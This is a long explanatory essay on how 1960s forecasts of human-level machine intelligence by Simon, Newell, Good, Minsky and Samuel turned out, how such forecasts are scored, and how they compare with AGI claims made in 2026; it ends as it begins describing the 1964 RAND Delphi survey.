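# How 1960s forecasts of machine intelligence turned out, and how they compare with expert AI timelines in 2026

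## What was forecast in the 1960s and how a forecast is scored

Artificial intelligence (AI) is the branch of computing that tries to make machines do things that require intelligence when people do them. The field got its name in the mid-1950s, and within a few years several of its founders were publicly predicting when a machine would match the human mind. Most of the dates they named fell before the end of the twentieth century and have passed. People now mostly cite these forecasts as a warning that anyone who expects human-level machines soon is probably making the same mistake as the founders, who were far too optimistic. Luke Muehlhauser (2016) examined that argument for the Open Philanthropy Project, a grant-making organisation, by going back to the original texts. He came to think that the early hype was real but that later writers commonly exaggerate it.

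### The first twenty years

In 1955 four men proposed a two-month summer project for ten people at Dartmouth College in New Hampshire. They were the mathematician John McCarthy; Marvin Minsky, a young Harvard researcher who worked with neural nets; Nathaniel Rochester, who had designed IBM's first mass-produced general-purpose computer; and Claude Shannon, who founded information theory. The project would start from the conjecture that a machine could simulate "every aspect of learning or any other feature of intelligence" if someone described it precisely enough. They hoped for a significant advance on at least one of a short list of problems, which included getting machines to use language, form abstractions and improve themselves. In *AI prediction case study 1*, Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh (2013) found the proposal careful rather than boastful, but badly short of qualifiers.

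Allen Newell and Herbert Simon came to the 1956 meeting from Carnegie Tech. Simon had studied how people make decisions. Newell, Simon, Minsky, McCarthy and their students did a major share of the early research, according to American Scientist's *The Manifest Destiny of Artificial Intelligence* (2012).

Early results gave them reason for confidence. Arthur Samuel of IBM started writing a checkers program in the early 1950s. It played against people and itself, adjusted its play after wins and losses, and soon began to beat him. Other programs proved theorems in geometry, solved analogy puzzles from IQ tests and recognised letters of the alphabet. Around 1960, a program at MIT called Baseball could answer a typed question about which team the Red Sox had lost to on a given day. It covered only one season and could not answer a question as simple as which team had won the most games.

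Armstrong and colleagues make a decent case that it wasn't foolish to expect a general mind to come out of this work. Computers were already doing complicated mathematics, which only clever people could do, so it seemed that the things any child can do would follow. Nobody had yet noticed what researchers now call Moravec's paradox, that high-level reasoning takes rather little computation while seeing and moving take an enormous amount. Muehlhauser adds that some of the founders thought of chess as the core of human thought, so in their view a program that played great chess would have captured the principles behind everything else. But there were also grounds for doubt at the time. Rochester's IBM 701 had 73,728 bits of memory, about nine kilobytes, and anyone who expected intelligence from a machine of that size was betting that most of what the brain does is unnecessary for it.

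Sources disagree about when the early confidence in AI collapsed. Muehlhauser puts the peak of the hype between 1956 and 1973. A critical report on machine translation led the US government to stop funding that work in 1966. In 1969 Minsky and Seymour Papert published a book proving limits on simple neural networks, and funding for neural-net research soon dwindled. Around 1973 DARPA, the US military's research agency, cut its AI funding, and the British government used the Lighthill report to justify ending support for AI research at all but two universities. Many histories call this the first "AI winter". But the AI researcher Nils Nilsson counts 1975 to 1985 as boom years in his history of the field, and one student who visited MIT's AI laboratory in 1974 remembered explosive growth. The sources agree more about expectations than about funding. By the mid-1970s most researchers had realised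 that matching the human mind would be much harder than they had thought, and few experts still discussed it as a medium-term prospect. Enthusiasm returned in the early 1980s for expert systems, programs that apply specialist knowledge in one narrow field, such as configuring computer orders.

### What the forecasts are about

The founders had no settled name for what they were predicting. The plainest name is human-level machine intelligence, meaning machines that can do about every intellectual task as well as a person. Most current forecasters write artificial general intelligence, or AGI, and mean roughly the same thing, but definitions can differ considerably. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize, 2026) defines AGI as a system that can acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. A machine that did every office job well, but only after training on a million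 worked examples of each, would come close to the plain definition and fail ARC Prize's. ARC Prize runs a series of reasoning tests, so its definition affects what people count as progress.

The intelligence explosion and the singularity are terms for what might follow AGI. In 1959 I. J. Good, a mathematician and cryptologist, described a machine good enough to design a better machine, which could then design one better still, and people would hand the problems of science and technology over to the machines. This process is called an intelligence explosion. The singularity is the popular name for the period of very fast change that an explosion would bring, and journalists use it loosely. El Cronista's *Elon Musk, Tesla and SpaceX chief, on AI* (2026) defines it as AI far surpassing human abilities and speeding up technology, while Inc. Russia, a business magazine, defines it as technology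 changing too fast for anyone to predict easily. A date for AGI is not a date for the singularity, because a forecaster can expect human-level machines without an explosion, for instance if each improvement turns out harder to find than the last.

People disagree about how close current systems come to any of this. In September 2026 OpenAI's model GPT-6 Astra solved the last FrontierMath Tier 4 problem that no AI had solved. Epoch AI, the research group behind the test, then declared the tier saturated, as the Chinese outlet QbitAI (2026) reported in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* A test is saturated when scores are so close to the maximum that it no longer separates strong systems. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* (2026), a typical FrontierMath problem takes a specialist several hours, and the hardest take several days. On ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar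 games without instructions, Astra scored 62.7% under ARC Prize's standard set-up and 99.9% under one that preserved the model's reasoning between requests. Adamczewski and Bloom (2026), in *FrontierMath Erdős*, gave five systems 68 unsolved conjectures, with no human help and $300 to spend on each; Astra settled 3% and the others none. On 20 November, Levent Alpöge of the AI company Anthropic released a proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, a question about prime numbers open since 1859. He had found the proof with the company's model Claude. Elon Musk announced that superintelligence, meaning intelligence far above the human level, had arrived, and welcomed everyone to the singularity. The AI researcher Yann LeCun replied, as NDTV reported in *AI's Mathematical Feat Sparks Superintelligence Debate* (2026), that fully autonomous driving still does not exist, though most teenagers learn to drive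 in twenty hours. Gary Marcus (2026), in *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude!*, argued that if AGI had arrived, Alpöge would not have had to guide the work for months.

### Scoring a dated prediction

Scoring a forecast means comparing its original text with what then happened. Later recollections are unreliable because, as Armstrong and colleagues point out, people tend to misremember their failed predictions as correct.

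In 1965, a hypothetical engineer publishes ten predictions about computers and gives each an 80% chance of coming true. Nine are for 1985, so their lead time, the time between a forecast and the date it names, is 20 years. Her tenth prediction, that a machine will equal a person at every intellectual task by 2030, has a lead time of 65 years.

In 1986 a scorer checks the nine predictions that have come due and finds six true and three false. Her hit rate, the share of her checkable predictions that came true by their date, is six out of nine, or 67%. Calibration measures how well stated confidence matches frequency. Events to which she gives 80% should happen about eight times in ten, so about seven of the nine predictions should have come true. She looks a little overconfident, but nine predictions are very few. Even if each had an 80% chance and the outcomes were independent, six or fewer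 would come true about one time in four.

A scorer can also fold confidence and outcome into one number, the Brier score. For each prediction, take the stated probability, subtract 1 if the event happened or 0 if it did not, and square the result. A correct prediction at 80% costs her (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04, and a wrong one costs (0.8 − 0)² = 0.64. Her average over the nine is

(6 × 0.04 + 3 × 0.64) / 9 = 0.24,

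where lower is better. Someone who wrote "50%" beside every item would have scored 0.25. So an engineer who was right two times out of three did barely better than a person with no opinion, because she was so sure about the three she got wrong. (None of these numbers takes account of difficulty. She could have raised her hit rate by predicting that computers would get cheaper.)

The median date of a group of forecasts is the middle answer. If five people are asked when they expect human-level machines and answer 1975, 1985, 2000, 2050 and never, the median is 2000. Researchers like medians partly because "never" can be ranked but not averaged. A single forecaster's median date is the year by which she thinks the event is as likely as not to have happened. If that year passes without the event, she has not made much of an error, because she assigned half the probability to later.

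### Why the real ones are harder

The engineer's list is easier to score than most forecasts from the 1960s. Her claims are checkable, she gives probabilities, and nine of her ten dates have passed.

Ambiguous wording causes the most trouble in scoring a forecast, even when the forecast is about a game with fixed rules. Suppose a forecast said that a computer would be the world's best checkers player. In 1992 a program called Chinook lost a match to Marion Tinsley, the leading human player, by four wins to two with 33 draws. In the rematch two years later, Tinsley withdrew because of illness after six draws, and Chinook became champion by forfeit. Tinsley died a few months later. Some scorers would say the forecast came true in 1994. Others would wait until 2007, when Chinook's makers finished a computation showing that perfect play from the opening position ends in a draw.

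A forecast that AI would prove the Riemann Hypothesis by 2030 would also be disputed, though forecasts about mathematics should be easy to score. The Lean and Mathlib communities, in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), certified Alpöge's proof the day after its release, using several independent proof-checking programs. The proof runs to 17 million lines of code, too long for any person to check, according to Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results*. In late November, Inc. Russia reported that the Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers a million-dollar prize for the problem, had not yet officially recognised it as solved. De Toffoli and Duede, in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, argue that a proof must give people understanding and that this one gives none. Marcus's point about the months of human guidance also applies.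 The machine checking leaves little doubt about the theorem, but whether "AI proved it" is true depends on what the forecaster meant by those words, which most forecasters do not write down.

Claims about "AGI" are even harder to score. In September 2026 Jensen Huang, then head of the chip maker Nvidia, said that AGI had arrived, and OpenAI's president Greg Brockman said he personally agreed. The AGI Society noted in *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) that neither man offered a definition or a test. The field's founders could be just as vague. Muehlhauser found that one of Simon's best-known statements was too unclear to pin down and had no explicit date.

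Forecasts without probabilities are also harder to score. If a forecaster writes that machines "may" surpass people within his lifetime, nothing that happens can prove him wrong. If he writes that they will, and they do not, a reader cannot tell whether he was nearly certain or thought the odds slightly better than even, which would be a much smaller mistake. A scorer can still compute a hit rate from such statements, but not calibration or a Brier score. Good is a partial exception among the founders, since he sometimes gave rough odds. The experts who answered a 1972 survey on the same question apparently had no way to state their confidence.

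Forecasts whose dates are still in the future distort the record, because a prediction that something will happen by a certain year can come true early but can fail only when the year is over. Inc. Russia reports that Shane Legg, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, recently raised his estimate of the chance of AGI before 2028 from 50% to 65%. His forecast has a date and a probability, but if AGI does not come, nobody can score it until 2028 begins. Similarly, a tally made today of forecasts of human-level machines can include those that named 1978 but not those that named 2050. The tally therefore consists mostly of forecasts by the people who expected such machines soonest, and all of them were wrong unless one accepts the disputed claims of 2026. Their poor record is due partly to overconfidence and partly to the order in which the dates come up.

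## Predictions by Minsky, Simon, Good and Samuel

### Simon and Newell's ten-year predictions

Herbert Simon made four of the best-known predictions in AI in a speech at the banquet of the Operations Research Society of America in Pittsburgh on 14 November 1957. Allen Newell contributed equally to the content, and Simon and Newell (1958) note in *Heuristic Problem Solving* that Simon only presented the paper.

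Conversable Economist, an economics blog, reprints much of the speech. Simon told his audience that they had become good at problems that can be put into numbers and solved by a known procedure, but that most executive decisions are not like this. An executive drafting a sick-leave policy works with words, and nobody has a formula for the quality of a school system. People handle such problems with heuristics, rules of thumb that often find a good answer but don't guarantee one. Simon claimed that he and his colleagues had begun to program computers to do the same, though he admitted that the successful examples were "still very few". One program had learned to tell a written O from an A. Another, which he and Newell had written with Cliff Shaw of the RAND Corporation, a research institute, proved theorems in logic. One computer designed small electric motors to order, one played checkers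 fairly well, and several could play rudimentary chess.

On that basis he predicted that within ten years:

- a digital computer would be "the world's chess champion, unless the rules bar it from competition";
- a computer would "discover and prove an important new mathematical theorem";
- a computer would write music that critics accepted "as possessing considerable aesthetic value";
- psychologists would state most of their theories as computer programs, or as qualitative statements "about the characteristics of computer programs".

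His confidence owed a lot to the logic program. Edward Feigenbaum, then a student of Simon's, remembered him walking into class in January 1956 and announcing: "Over Christmas, Allen Newell and I invented a thinking machine." McCorduck (2019), in *This Could Be Important*, a memoir of her decades among AI researchers, adds that no program was running at the time. Simon had got his family to act out the steps, each of them playing a part of the program, and once that worked he considered the matter all over but the shouting. The coding turned out to be slow and full of bugs, but the program did work in the end. Someone who had just watched a parlour game turn into a working theorem prover might well think ten years a long time. (When McCorduck repeated the Christmas remark to Simon years later, he laughed and asked whether he had really said that.)

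The mathematician Richard Bellman objected almost at once in a letter to the journal that had printed the speech. Simon and Newell (1958) answered each of his points in *Letter to the Editor—Reply*, where they summarised him as calling their predictions "incorrect, irresponsible, and sensationalist".

None of the four predictions had come true when the ten years ended in November 1967. The chess prediction has come closest since then. In 1997, about forty years after the speech, IBM's computer Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov in a six-game match. A few months later, Sullivan (1997) assessed all four in a mailing-list message, *Simon and Newell's classic AI predictions*. He called the chess prediction only arguably fulfilled, because Kasparov's title was not at stake, though most people regarded him as the best human player. The prediction's exception for rules barring a computer does not excuse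 the missed deadline, because no program in 1967 was good enough to win the title.

The chess prediction came true thirty years late, and Deep Blue's victory was also much weaker evidence about general intelligence than Simon would have assumed in 1957. The field's founders had considered chess the core of human thought, but American Heritage's *The Myth of Artificial Intelligence* (2001) reports that most people eventually took the match to show only that massive calculation was enough to play chess.

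Whether the prediction about mathematics came true depends on what "discover" means. In 1996 a program at Argonne National Laboratory proved that all Robbins algebras are Boolean, answering a question in logic that Herbert Robbins had posed in the 1930s and that some well-known mathematicians had failed to settle. Sullivan thought this the closest match, but pointed out that the program had only proved the statement and had not come up with it. Other famous computer proofs, like that of the four-colour theorem (four colours are enough for any flat map if neighbouring countries must differ), needed people and machines together. Requiring the theorem to be the machine's own idea seems too strict. Even the proof of the Riemann Hypothesis in November 2026 would fail that test, since the idea was Riemann's, and Simon described his own logic program as discovering proofs of theorems that came from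 a textbook by Whitehead and Russell. On his usage the Robbins result counts, 29 years late, if one considers it important. The Riemann Hypothesis is clearly important, but whether its proof counts depends on how much of the credit goes to Levent Alpöge, who guided the model.

Nobody can score Simon's music prediction properly, because he named no critics and no test. He had some grounds for it, since the ILLIAC computer at the University of Illinois was already composing music using what he believed were Palestrina's rules of counterpoint, and "a competent judge" had told him that the results were aesthetically interesting. Forty years later Sullivan could think of no example and hoped that someone else on the mailing list would know of one. By 2026 some critics have probably praised a computer's music, which would fulfill the prediction if Simon meant a few critics but not if he meant critics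 in general.

His prediction about psychology failed, and probably still hasn't come true. Sullivan noted that computer models of thought had become influential by 1997, but that is a much weaker claim than "most theories", and nobody seems to have counted. Conversable Economist omits the prediction's last six words, so its version says only that theories will take the form of programs "or of qualitative statements". That version was almost certain to be right, because psychologists had always stated most of their theories qualitatively. Small copying errors like this are common in retellings of early AI forecasts, and they don't always make the forecaster look worse.

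Right after the four predictions, Simon made a vaguer and much bigger claim. He said that machines that think, learn and create already existed, and that "in a visible future" the range of problems they could handle would be "coextensive with the range to which the human mind has been applied". Muehlhauser found this statement too unclear to pin down. Next to four ten-year predictions, it sounds as if Simon meant a matter of decades, but he gave no date, so any score depends on the deadline the scorer chooses.

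### "Any work that a man can do"

In a 1960 essay on automation, Simon wrote that machines would be "capable, within twenty years, of doing any work that a man can do". People quote this more than almost any other early forecast, usually as a claim that machines would match humans at everything by 1980.

The surrounding sentences weaken the usual reading of Simon's prediction. His sentence begins with "Technologically", and the next begins with "Economically" and lists the jobs in which he expected people to keep their greatest comparative advantage, meaning those where machines would outdo them least. Most involve rough physical surroundings or dealing with people face to face, but he also included "some kinds of nonprogrammed problem solving". He would have had little reason to include problem solving if he expected machines to equal the human mind by 1980. Muehlhauser concludes that it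 isn't clear that Simon was talking about human-level machine intelligence at all.

Simon was describing an office in 1980 with people in it, so it seems wrong to read his quotation as predicting a world in which nobody needs human workers. But "any work" is a very broad phrase, and as a statement of what machines could do, the claim was badly wrong in 1980. The people in Simon's office don't narrow it. Comparative advantage depends on relative cost, so he could consistently have believed that a machine would be able to do every job and that people would still hold many of them.

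Retellings of Simon's remark have also changed its date. American Heritage places it around the same time as a 1967 statement by Minsky, omits the context, and gives the deadline as 1985, five years later than Simon's. The extra five years probably come from counting from a 1965 book in which Simon reprinted the essay.

### Good's four dates

I. J. Good gave the most precise forecasts of the group, and he kept changing them. In 1959 he guessed that "a really useful artificial brain" would take "20 years multiplied or divided by 1 1/2" to develop. That is a range of about 13 to 30 years, or 1972 to 1989, with 1979 as the central date. Multiplying and dividing suits this kind of guess because a project can overrun by far more than it can finish early. He thought a machine good enough to set off the intelligence explosion might cost $100 million.

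He attached a condition that is easy to miss. The twenty years applied only if someone built the machine within the next hundred years, which he thought "odds on", meaning more likely than not. This makes the forecast a good deal weaker than it looks. Suppose that by "odds on" he meant 60%, and that, if the machine did arrive within the century, he saw five chances in six that it would come by the end of his range. Then his probability for a useful artificial brain by 1989 was

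0.6 × 5/6 = 0.5,

and its absence in 1989 should have surprised him about as much as a coin landing tails. The figures of 60% and five in six are invented, and Good may have been much surer than that. But a reader who leaves out the condition turns a hedged guess into a flat prediction.

In 1962 Good guessed, "for what it is worth", that in 1978 people would build an intelligent machine, educate it, teach it how it was made and ask it to design a larger and cheaper one. He argued from evolution, which took billions of years to produce a human baby, with only about a million of those years spent in human form. He reasoned that the hard part was therefore to build a machine "with the latent intelligence of a small lizard", which can't play checkers. Getting from the lizard to the baby would cost many times more but would be the same sort of work, and spending a small percentage more would produce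 "the baby Newton and better". He put the cost at 10 to the power of 8.7 ± 1.0 dollars, or about $500 million, give or take a factor of ten.

Good's lizard argument is better than most of what people wrote about AI in 1962. He saw that the abilities people share with animals might be the difficult ones, while many of his contemporaries started from chess and assumed that whatever a lizard does would be easy. His insight is close to what researchers later called Moravec's paradox, but he had no way to derive a date from it. If evolution needed nearly all of its billions of years to reach the lizard, sixteen years seems a strangely short time to allow human engineers. Events also didn't follow the order his argument suggested, since programs reached championship chess and research mathematics before anyone had built a machine with a lizard's abilities.

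In 1965 Good introduced the term "ultraintelligent machine" for one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". He thought it "more probable than not" that somebody would build one within the twentieth century. In 1970 he forecast its arrival for "c. 1994 ± 10", or between 1984 and 2004.

Good's four dates, 1979, 1978, 2000 and 1994, are not quite forecasts of the same thing. The first was for a useful artificial brain, which is less than an ultraintelligent machine. The third, from 1965, gives only an outer limit. Someone whose median date was still 1978 could truthfully have said that the machine would more probably than not arrive by 2000, so Good may not have changed his mind between 1962 and 1965. He clearly had by 1970, when his central date was 1994, sixteen years later than the one he gave in 1962. To his credit, he noticed that progress was slow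 and said so in print with a new date, and he seems to have been the only one of the four forecasters who did.

His error bars were still far too narrow. Good did not explain what he meant by "± 10". If he meant one standard deviation on a bell curve, as a physicist would, he gave the ultraintelligent machine less than one chance in a thousand of arriving later than 2026. The nearest thing to a fulfilment is Elon Musk's announcement in November 2026 that superintelligence has arrived, but few people would accept it as evidence of a machine that far surpasses the cleverest human at everything.

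### Minsky's own words, 1961 to 1968

In 1961, when he was 33, Marvin Minsky wrote that "within our lifetime machines may surpass us in general intelligence." He called himself very optimistic about how the work would eventually turn out, and believed that Simon and his colleagues agreed with him. If "our lifetime" meant his own, the forecast covered the 55 years until his death in 2016, when no such machine existed. If he also meant his readers' lifetimes, the forecast might still be open in 2026, when someone who read the paper at 20 on its publication would be 85. He was not strictly wrong on either reading, because he wrote only that machines "may" surpass us.

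In a panel discussion the same year, Minsky said he thought it possible, "although I doubt it", that an IBM 704 with a larger memory could be as intelligent as a person in fairly broad areas. The 704 was a computer of the mid-1950s, and a Samsung phone sold sixty years later is about 2.9 million times faster. He was also ready to bet that the same machine, with the right program, could read printed letters faster than a human. On this view, the hardware was already nearly good enough and researchers lacked ideas. Someone who believes that has no trend to extrapolate, because the missing idea might turn up next year or in fifty years. This helps explain the optimism, since it is easy to feel that the idea is close when new ones have been arriving every few months.

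Minsky's firmest forecast in print dates from 1967. He listed what machines could already do, from playing games to handling abstract mathematics and some ordinary language, and said he was convinced that within a generation "few compartments of intellect will remain outside the machine's realm". By then, he wrote, researchers would have "substantially solved" the problem of creating artificial intelligence. If a generation is 25 or 30 years, the deadline fell between 1992 and 1997. The forecast failed by his own account. By 1982, according to American Heritage, he was calling AI "one of the hardest" problems science had ever taken on. In a November 2010 interview for NOVA's *Artificial Intelligence Pioneer*, he discussed, among other subjects, what a five-year-old can do that the smartest machine cannot.

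A year after his 1967 forecast, Minsky sounded more careful. His group at MIT had connected a computer to a television camera and a mechanical arm, and the system could recognise blocks, sort them and stack them into towers. MIT Technology Review's *The Tricky Challenge of Making Machines That See* (1968) quotes him as saying, "We do not like to predict how far artificial intelligence can be carried", but the rest of his sentence limits this to what people could do with the ideas and programming techniques they already had. He added that a problem can look insurmountable until somebody has a simple new idea that makes it disappear, so he might still have expected a great deal of progress within thirty years.

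### The *Life* magazine quotation

The most extreme forecast attributed to Minsky appeared in the popular magazine *Life* on 20 November 1970. The reporter Brad Darrach had visited the Stanford Research Institute to write about a wheeled robot. In *Shaky, the first electronic person*, Darrach (1970) reported that Minsky predicted "with quiet certitude" that "in from three to eight years" there would be a machine "with the general intelligence of an average human being". It would be able to read Shakespeare, grease a car, play office politics, tell a joke and have a fight. It would then start to educate itself, reach genius level in a few months, and a few months later have powers that nobody could calculate. Darrach wrote that he had checked this with other researchers. Many thought the timetable somewhat wishful and asked for fifteen years, but according to Darrach they all agreed that the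 machine would come.

If Minsky said what Darrach quoted him as saying, it was a forecast for 1973 to 1978 and one of the worst in the history of AI. Muehlhauser collected evidence from several histories of the field that Minsky denied it at the time. Daniel Crevier's history records that Minsky vehemently denied the statement when he saw it in print and issued a letter denouncing the article. McCorduck's earlier history describes a long rebuttal in which he disowned the quotations. Much later, in an interview that Stork (1998) published as a chapter of *HAL's Legacy*, Minsky said that Darrach's quotation was "made up".

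Darrach was careless about easily checked facts. He misspelled the name of the robot, Shakey, as "Shaky" from the title onwards, and called Alan Turing "Ronald Turing". He also wrote that the robot, with the right equipment, could travel about the moon for months without a signal from Earth, gathering rocks and laying planks across crevices, but according to Crevier it could barely get down a straight corridor.

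The article opens with Darrach following the robot down a hall at about four miles an hour. The robot inspects one room after another, finds a block on a platform, fetches a ramp and pushes the block off. The most damaging accusation came from Bert Raphael, one of the robot's builders, who told McCorduck that his group was switching from one computer system to another during the whole visit and never demonstrated anything. He also said many of the direct quotations were imaginary or "completely out of context". If Raphael was right, Darrach invented or borrowed a scene he presented as an eyewitness, and a reporter who would do that could also have embellished quotations.

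Raphael and Minsky both had a reason to distance themselves from an embarrassing article, so their word alone doesn't settle whether the quotation is accurate. If it was "out of context" rather than "imaginary", Minsky may have said something similar, perhaps as a best case or in fun. Nobody seems to have produced a copy of the long rebuttal, and Muehlhauser lists finding one among the things he would still like to see done. Minsky's other statements from those years make the quotation less plausible, though. In 1967 he had written "within a generation" under his own name. To arrive at three to eight years by 1970, he would have had to shorten his forecast to a third or less while Good was lengthening his. The quotation probably misrepresents Minsky, and it shouldn't be counted as his forecast.

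Writers still use the quotation regularly. *This week in The History of AI*, a feature on the website AIWS.net, presents it as a milestone and calls the robot "Shakey the Dog". Darrach's article also quoted Minsky on what might follow if computers took control: "If we're lucky, they might decide to keep us as pets." *American Heritage* instead has him boasting, in about 1967, that within ten years computers "won't even keep us as pets". McCorduck attributes the idea to Ed Fredkin of MIT.

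Minsky's actual views in 1970 are harder to establish, because most of the evidence that he was cautious comes from Minsky himself, decades later. In the interview in Stork's book, he said he had believed in "realism", and explained this by citing John McCarthy's remark that an intelligent system would take between four and four hundred years. The earliest report Muehlhauser found of Minsky quoting that remark is from 1981. The earliest he found of McCarthy saying anything similar is from 1977, when McCarthy gave "five to 500 years" and said that the job needed 1.7 Einsteins and 0.3 of a Manhattan Project, with the Einsteins first. Most of the field had become cautious by then, so neither report is good evidence of what Minsky believed in 1970.

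Minsky also recalled advising Stanley Kubrick on the background of the film *2001*. In Web of Stories' *Advising Stanley Kubrick on 2001*, which Christopher Sykes recorded in January 2011, Minsky says Kubrick asked him whether computers would speak coherently by 2001. He remembers answering that their voices would be very good but that he doubted they would understand much of what they were saying, and he adds that this turned out to be true. His memory may be accurate. But the film came out in 1968, so the conversation took place around the time he was writing that the problem of artificial intelligence would be substantially solved within a generation. His written forecast that few compartments of intellect would remain outside the machine's realm by the mid-1990s is hard to reconcile with doubting that machines would understand their own sentences in 2001. The printed forecast should be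 given more weight than a memory recorded more than forty years later.

### Samuel's list for 1984

Arthur Samuel, who wrote the checkers program at IBM, is the only one of the four forecasters who graded his own predictions item by item. A few years after the Dartmouth meeting, he published two papers about what computers would be doing in 1984. When asked in 1981 what he had expected in 1956, Samuel answered that it is extremely hard to remember what one used to think, and quoted his papers instead. His audit is much more useful than most reminiscences because it doesn't rely on memory, though he was grading himself and did so three years before the deadline.

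Samuel was right that computers would take over business record-keeping. He made the forecast in "The Banishment of Paper-Work", and it brought him some of his most critical mail, mainly from England. The letter writers objected that firms needed an audit trail and human bookkeepers who could testify in court. By 1981 no bank or airline reservation system could function without computers. Samuel called the record-keeping forecast the least far-out of his predictions, since computers were already moving into offices when he made it. He had also expected machines to become much smaller and cheaper and about a thousand times faster, and he considered those predictions largely fulfilled.

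He also did well on personal computers, predicting that they would be widely used both as computers in their own right and as terminals for reaching large central data banks from anywhere. In 1981 he thought the world was well on the way to this, except for portability. He had imagined terminals that were cheap, fit in a vest pocket and were as easy to talk to as an intelligent servant. Such terminals did not arrive until the smartphone, which about two-thirds of American adults had by 2018, according to McCorduck.

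Many of his predictions came true late. He had imagined people browsing the fiction section of a central library from home, watching any film ever made "for a suitable fee", or looking up the previous day's production figures for tin in Bolivia. Nearly all of that exists in 2026. He also expected libraries of printed books in the more advanced countries to shrink to a few museums, which has not happened. He expected automatic translation over the telephone to be in use by 1984, though perhaps not in general use. It depends on speech recognition, which by McCorduck's account matched human accuracy in one limited domain in 2017. He also thought programming would consist of stating what one wanted and answering the computer's questions about anything unclear. Programmers in 2026 do work that way with AI systems, though nobody did in 1984.

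Samuel's error is easiest to measure in games, because he predicted that the world champions at checkers, chess and go would all "have met defeat" by 1984. The program Chinook took the checkers title by forfeit in 1994, Deep Blue beat Kasparov at chess in 1997, and DeepMind's AlphaGo beat the leading human go players in 2016 and 2017. His prediction was too early by ten years for checkers, thirteen for chess and about thirty-two for go, and he gave no sign of expecting go to be so much harder than the other two games.

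Two of his bolder predictions concerned the arts. Computers would have largely taken over the composing and arranging of popular music, and they would turn out detective stories "by the million". In 1981 his whole comment on this was "Well, well." On science he had been cautious. He predicted that by 1984 computers would have contributed less to mathematics and science than some people were saying, and that every attempt to make them truly creative would have failed. That was a fair description of 1984. Simon and Newell had promised an important new theorem by 1967, so on this point the engineer who built a learning machine judged the next twenty years far better than the two men who had built a theorem prover. (His predictions about jobs and the working week were a mixture of hits and misses.)

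Samuel gave several reasons for his errors. He believed that people usually overestimate what can be done in a short time and underestimate what can be done over a longer one, because they think linearly while progress tends to be exponential. He had deliberately tried to think exponentially, and feared that he had overdone it. He also admitted that he had made the predictions as advanced as he could because he was working for IBM and wanted the public to notice the computer.

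He also gave explanations specific to the technology. Terminals, data transmission and programming languages had improved more slowly than the central machines. He had wanted the whole telephone system converted to packet switching, which sends messages in small separate pieces as the internet does, but the phone companies had billions of dollars invested in wired connections. Human translators were so badly paid that nobody had much reason to spend money replacing them. Government agencies had come to demand immediate results from research. He maintained that speech recognition would already have been working by 1981 if someone had funded it steadily from the early 1950s.

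These reasons are convincing for the online library, which was held back by a lack of wires and cheap terminals. They explain much less about the predictions that required machine intelligence. Samuel had expected researchers to perfect machine learning well before 1984 and every computer's operating system to include it. Better telephone lines would not have made that happen. Computers became roughly a thousand times faster, as he had forecast, but researchers still had not perfected machine learning. His suggestion about speech recognition cannot be tested, and almost any researcher would say the same about their own underfunded project.

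Samuel said he would have made much the same list if he had been asked about the year 2000, and that many of the unmet predictions might well come true by then. His predictions about checkers and chess had come true by 2000, but those about go, translated phone calls and programming in plain language had not. He wasn't a wild optimist by his field's standards, and had complained in print about its "lunatic fringe". He ended the audit by arguing that his old views were not far out of line with what anyone knew at the time.

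### Lead times and errors

Samuel and Simon both predicted that a computer would beat the world chess champion. Simon allowed ten years, and his forecast was thirty years too early. Samuel's was thirteen years too early, a smaller error mainly because he allowed about twenty years. The forecasts of general intelligence can't be compared in this way because the event has no agreed date. In the table below, "47+" means that a forecast was 47 years overdue in 2026 and still unfulfilled. If AGI arrived in 2026, as some claim, some of those rows would lose the plus sign, but the number of years would stay the same. For forecasts with a range, the error is counted from the central date.

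| Forecast | Date named | Lead time (years) | Outcome by 2026 | Error (years) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simon and Newell 1957: chess champion | 1967 | 10 | 1997, not a title match | 30 |
| Simon and Newell 1957: important new theorem | 1967 | 10 | 1996 at the earliest | 29 or more |
| Simon and Newell 1957: music that critics value | 1967 | 10 | No agreed test | Cannot be scored |
| Simon and Newell 1957: most psychological theories as programs | 1967 | 10 | Probably still false | 59+ |
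| Good 1959: useful artificial brain, if within a century | 1979 (1972–1989) | 20 | Disputed | 47+ |
| Simon 1960: machines capable of any work | 1980 | 20 | No | 46+ |
| Minsky 1961: machines "may" surpass us in our lifetime | 2016, if he meant his own | 55 | Not by 2016 | None, because of "may" |
| Good 1962: intelligence explosion | 1978 | 16 | Disputed | 48+ |
| Samuel, early 1960s: checkers champion beaten | 1984 | About 20 | 1994, by forfeit | 10 |
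| Samuel, early 1960s: chess champion beaten | 1984 | About 20 | 1997 | 13 |
| Samuel, early 1960s: go champion beaten | 1984 | About 20 | 2016–2017 | 32–33 |
| Good 1965: ultraintelligent machine, more probable than not | 2000 | 35 | Disputed | 26+ |
| Minsky 1967: AI "substantially solved" | 1992–1997 | 25–30 | Disputed | 29+ from the later date |
| Good 1970: ultraintelligent machine | 1994 (1984–2004) | 24 | Disputed | 32+ |
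| *Life* 1970: average human intelligence (Minsky denied saying it) | 1973–1978 | 3–8 | Disputed | 48+ from the later date |

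## The expert surveys of 1964 and 1972

Minsky, Simon, Good and Samuel were unusually willing to make predictions, so they may not have been typical of their field. Two surveys give some idea of what a wider group of experts expected. The RAND Corporation ran one in 1963 and 1964 on topics ranging from birth control to Moon bases, including intelligent machines. In the other, from 1972, computer scientists were asked directly about human-level machines.

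### How the Delphi method works

In *Report on a Long-Range Forecasting Study* (1964), Gordon and Helmer set out to forecast up to fifty years ahead. They had no theory for doing this, but governments already planned that far ahead for schools, cities and weapons, and so already relied on somebody's guesses. Gordon and Helmer thought that collecting experts' guesses systematically would be an improvement.

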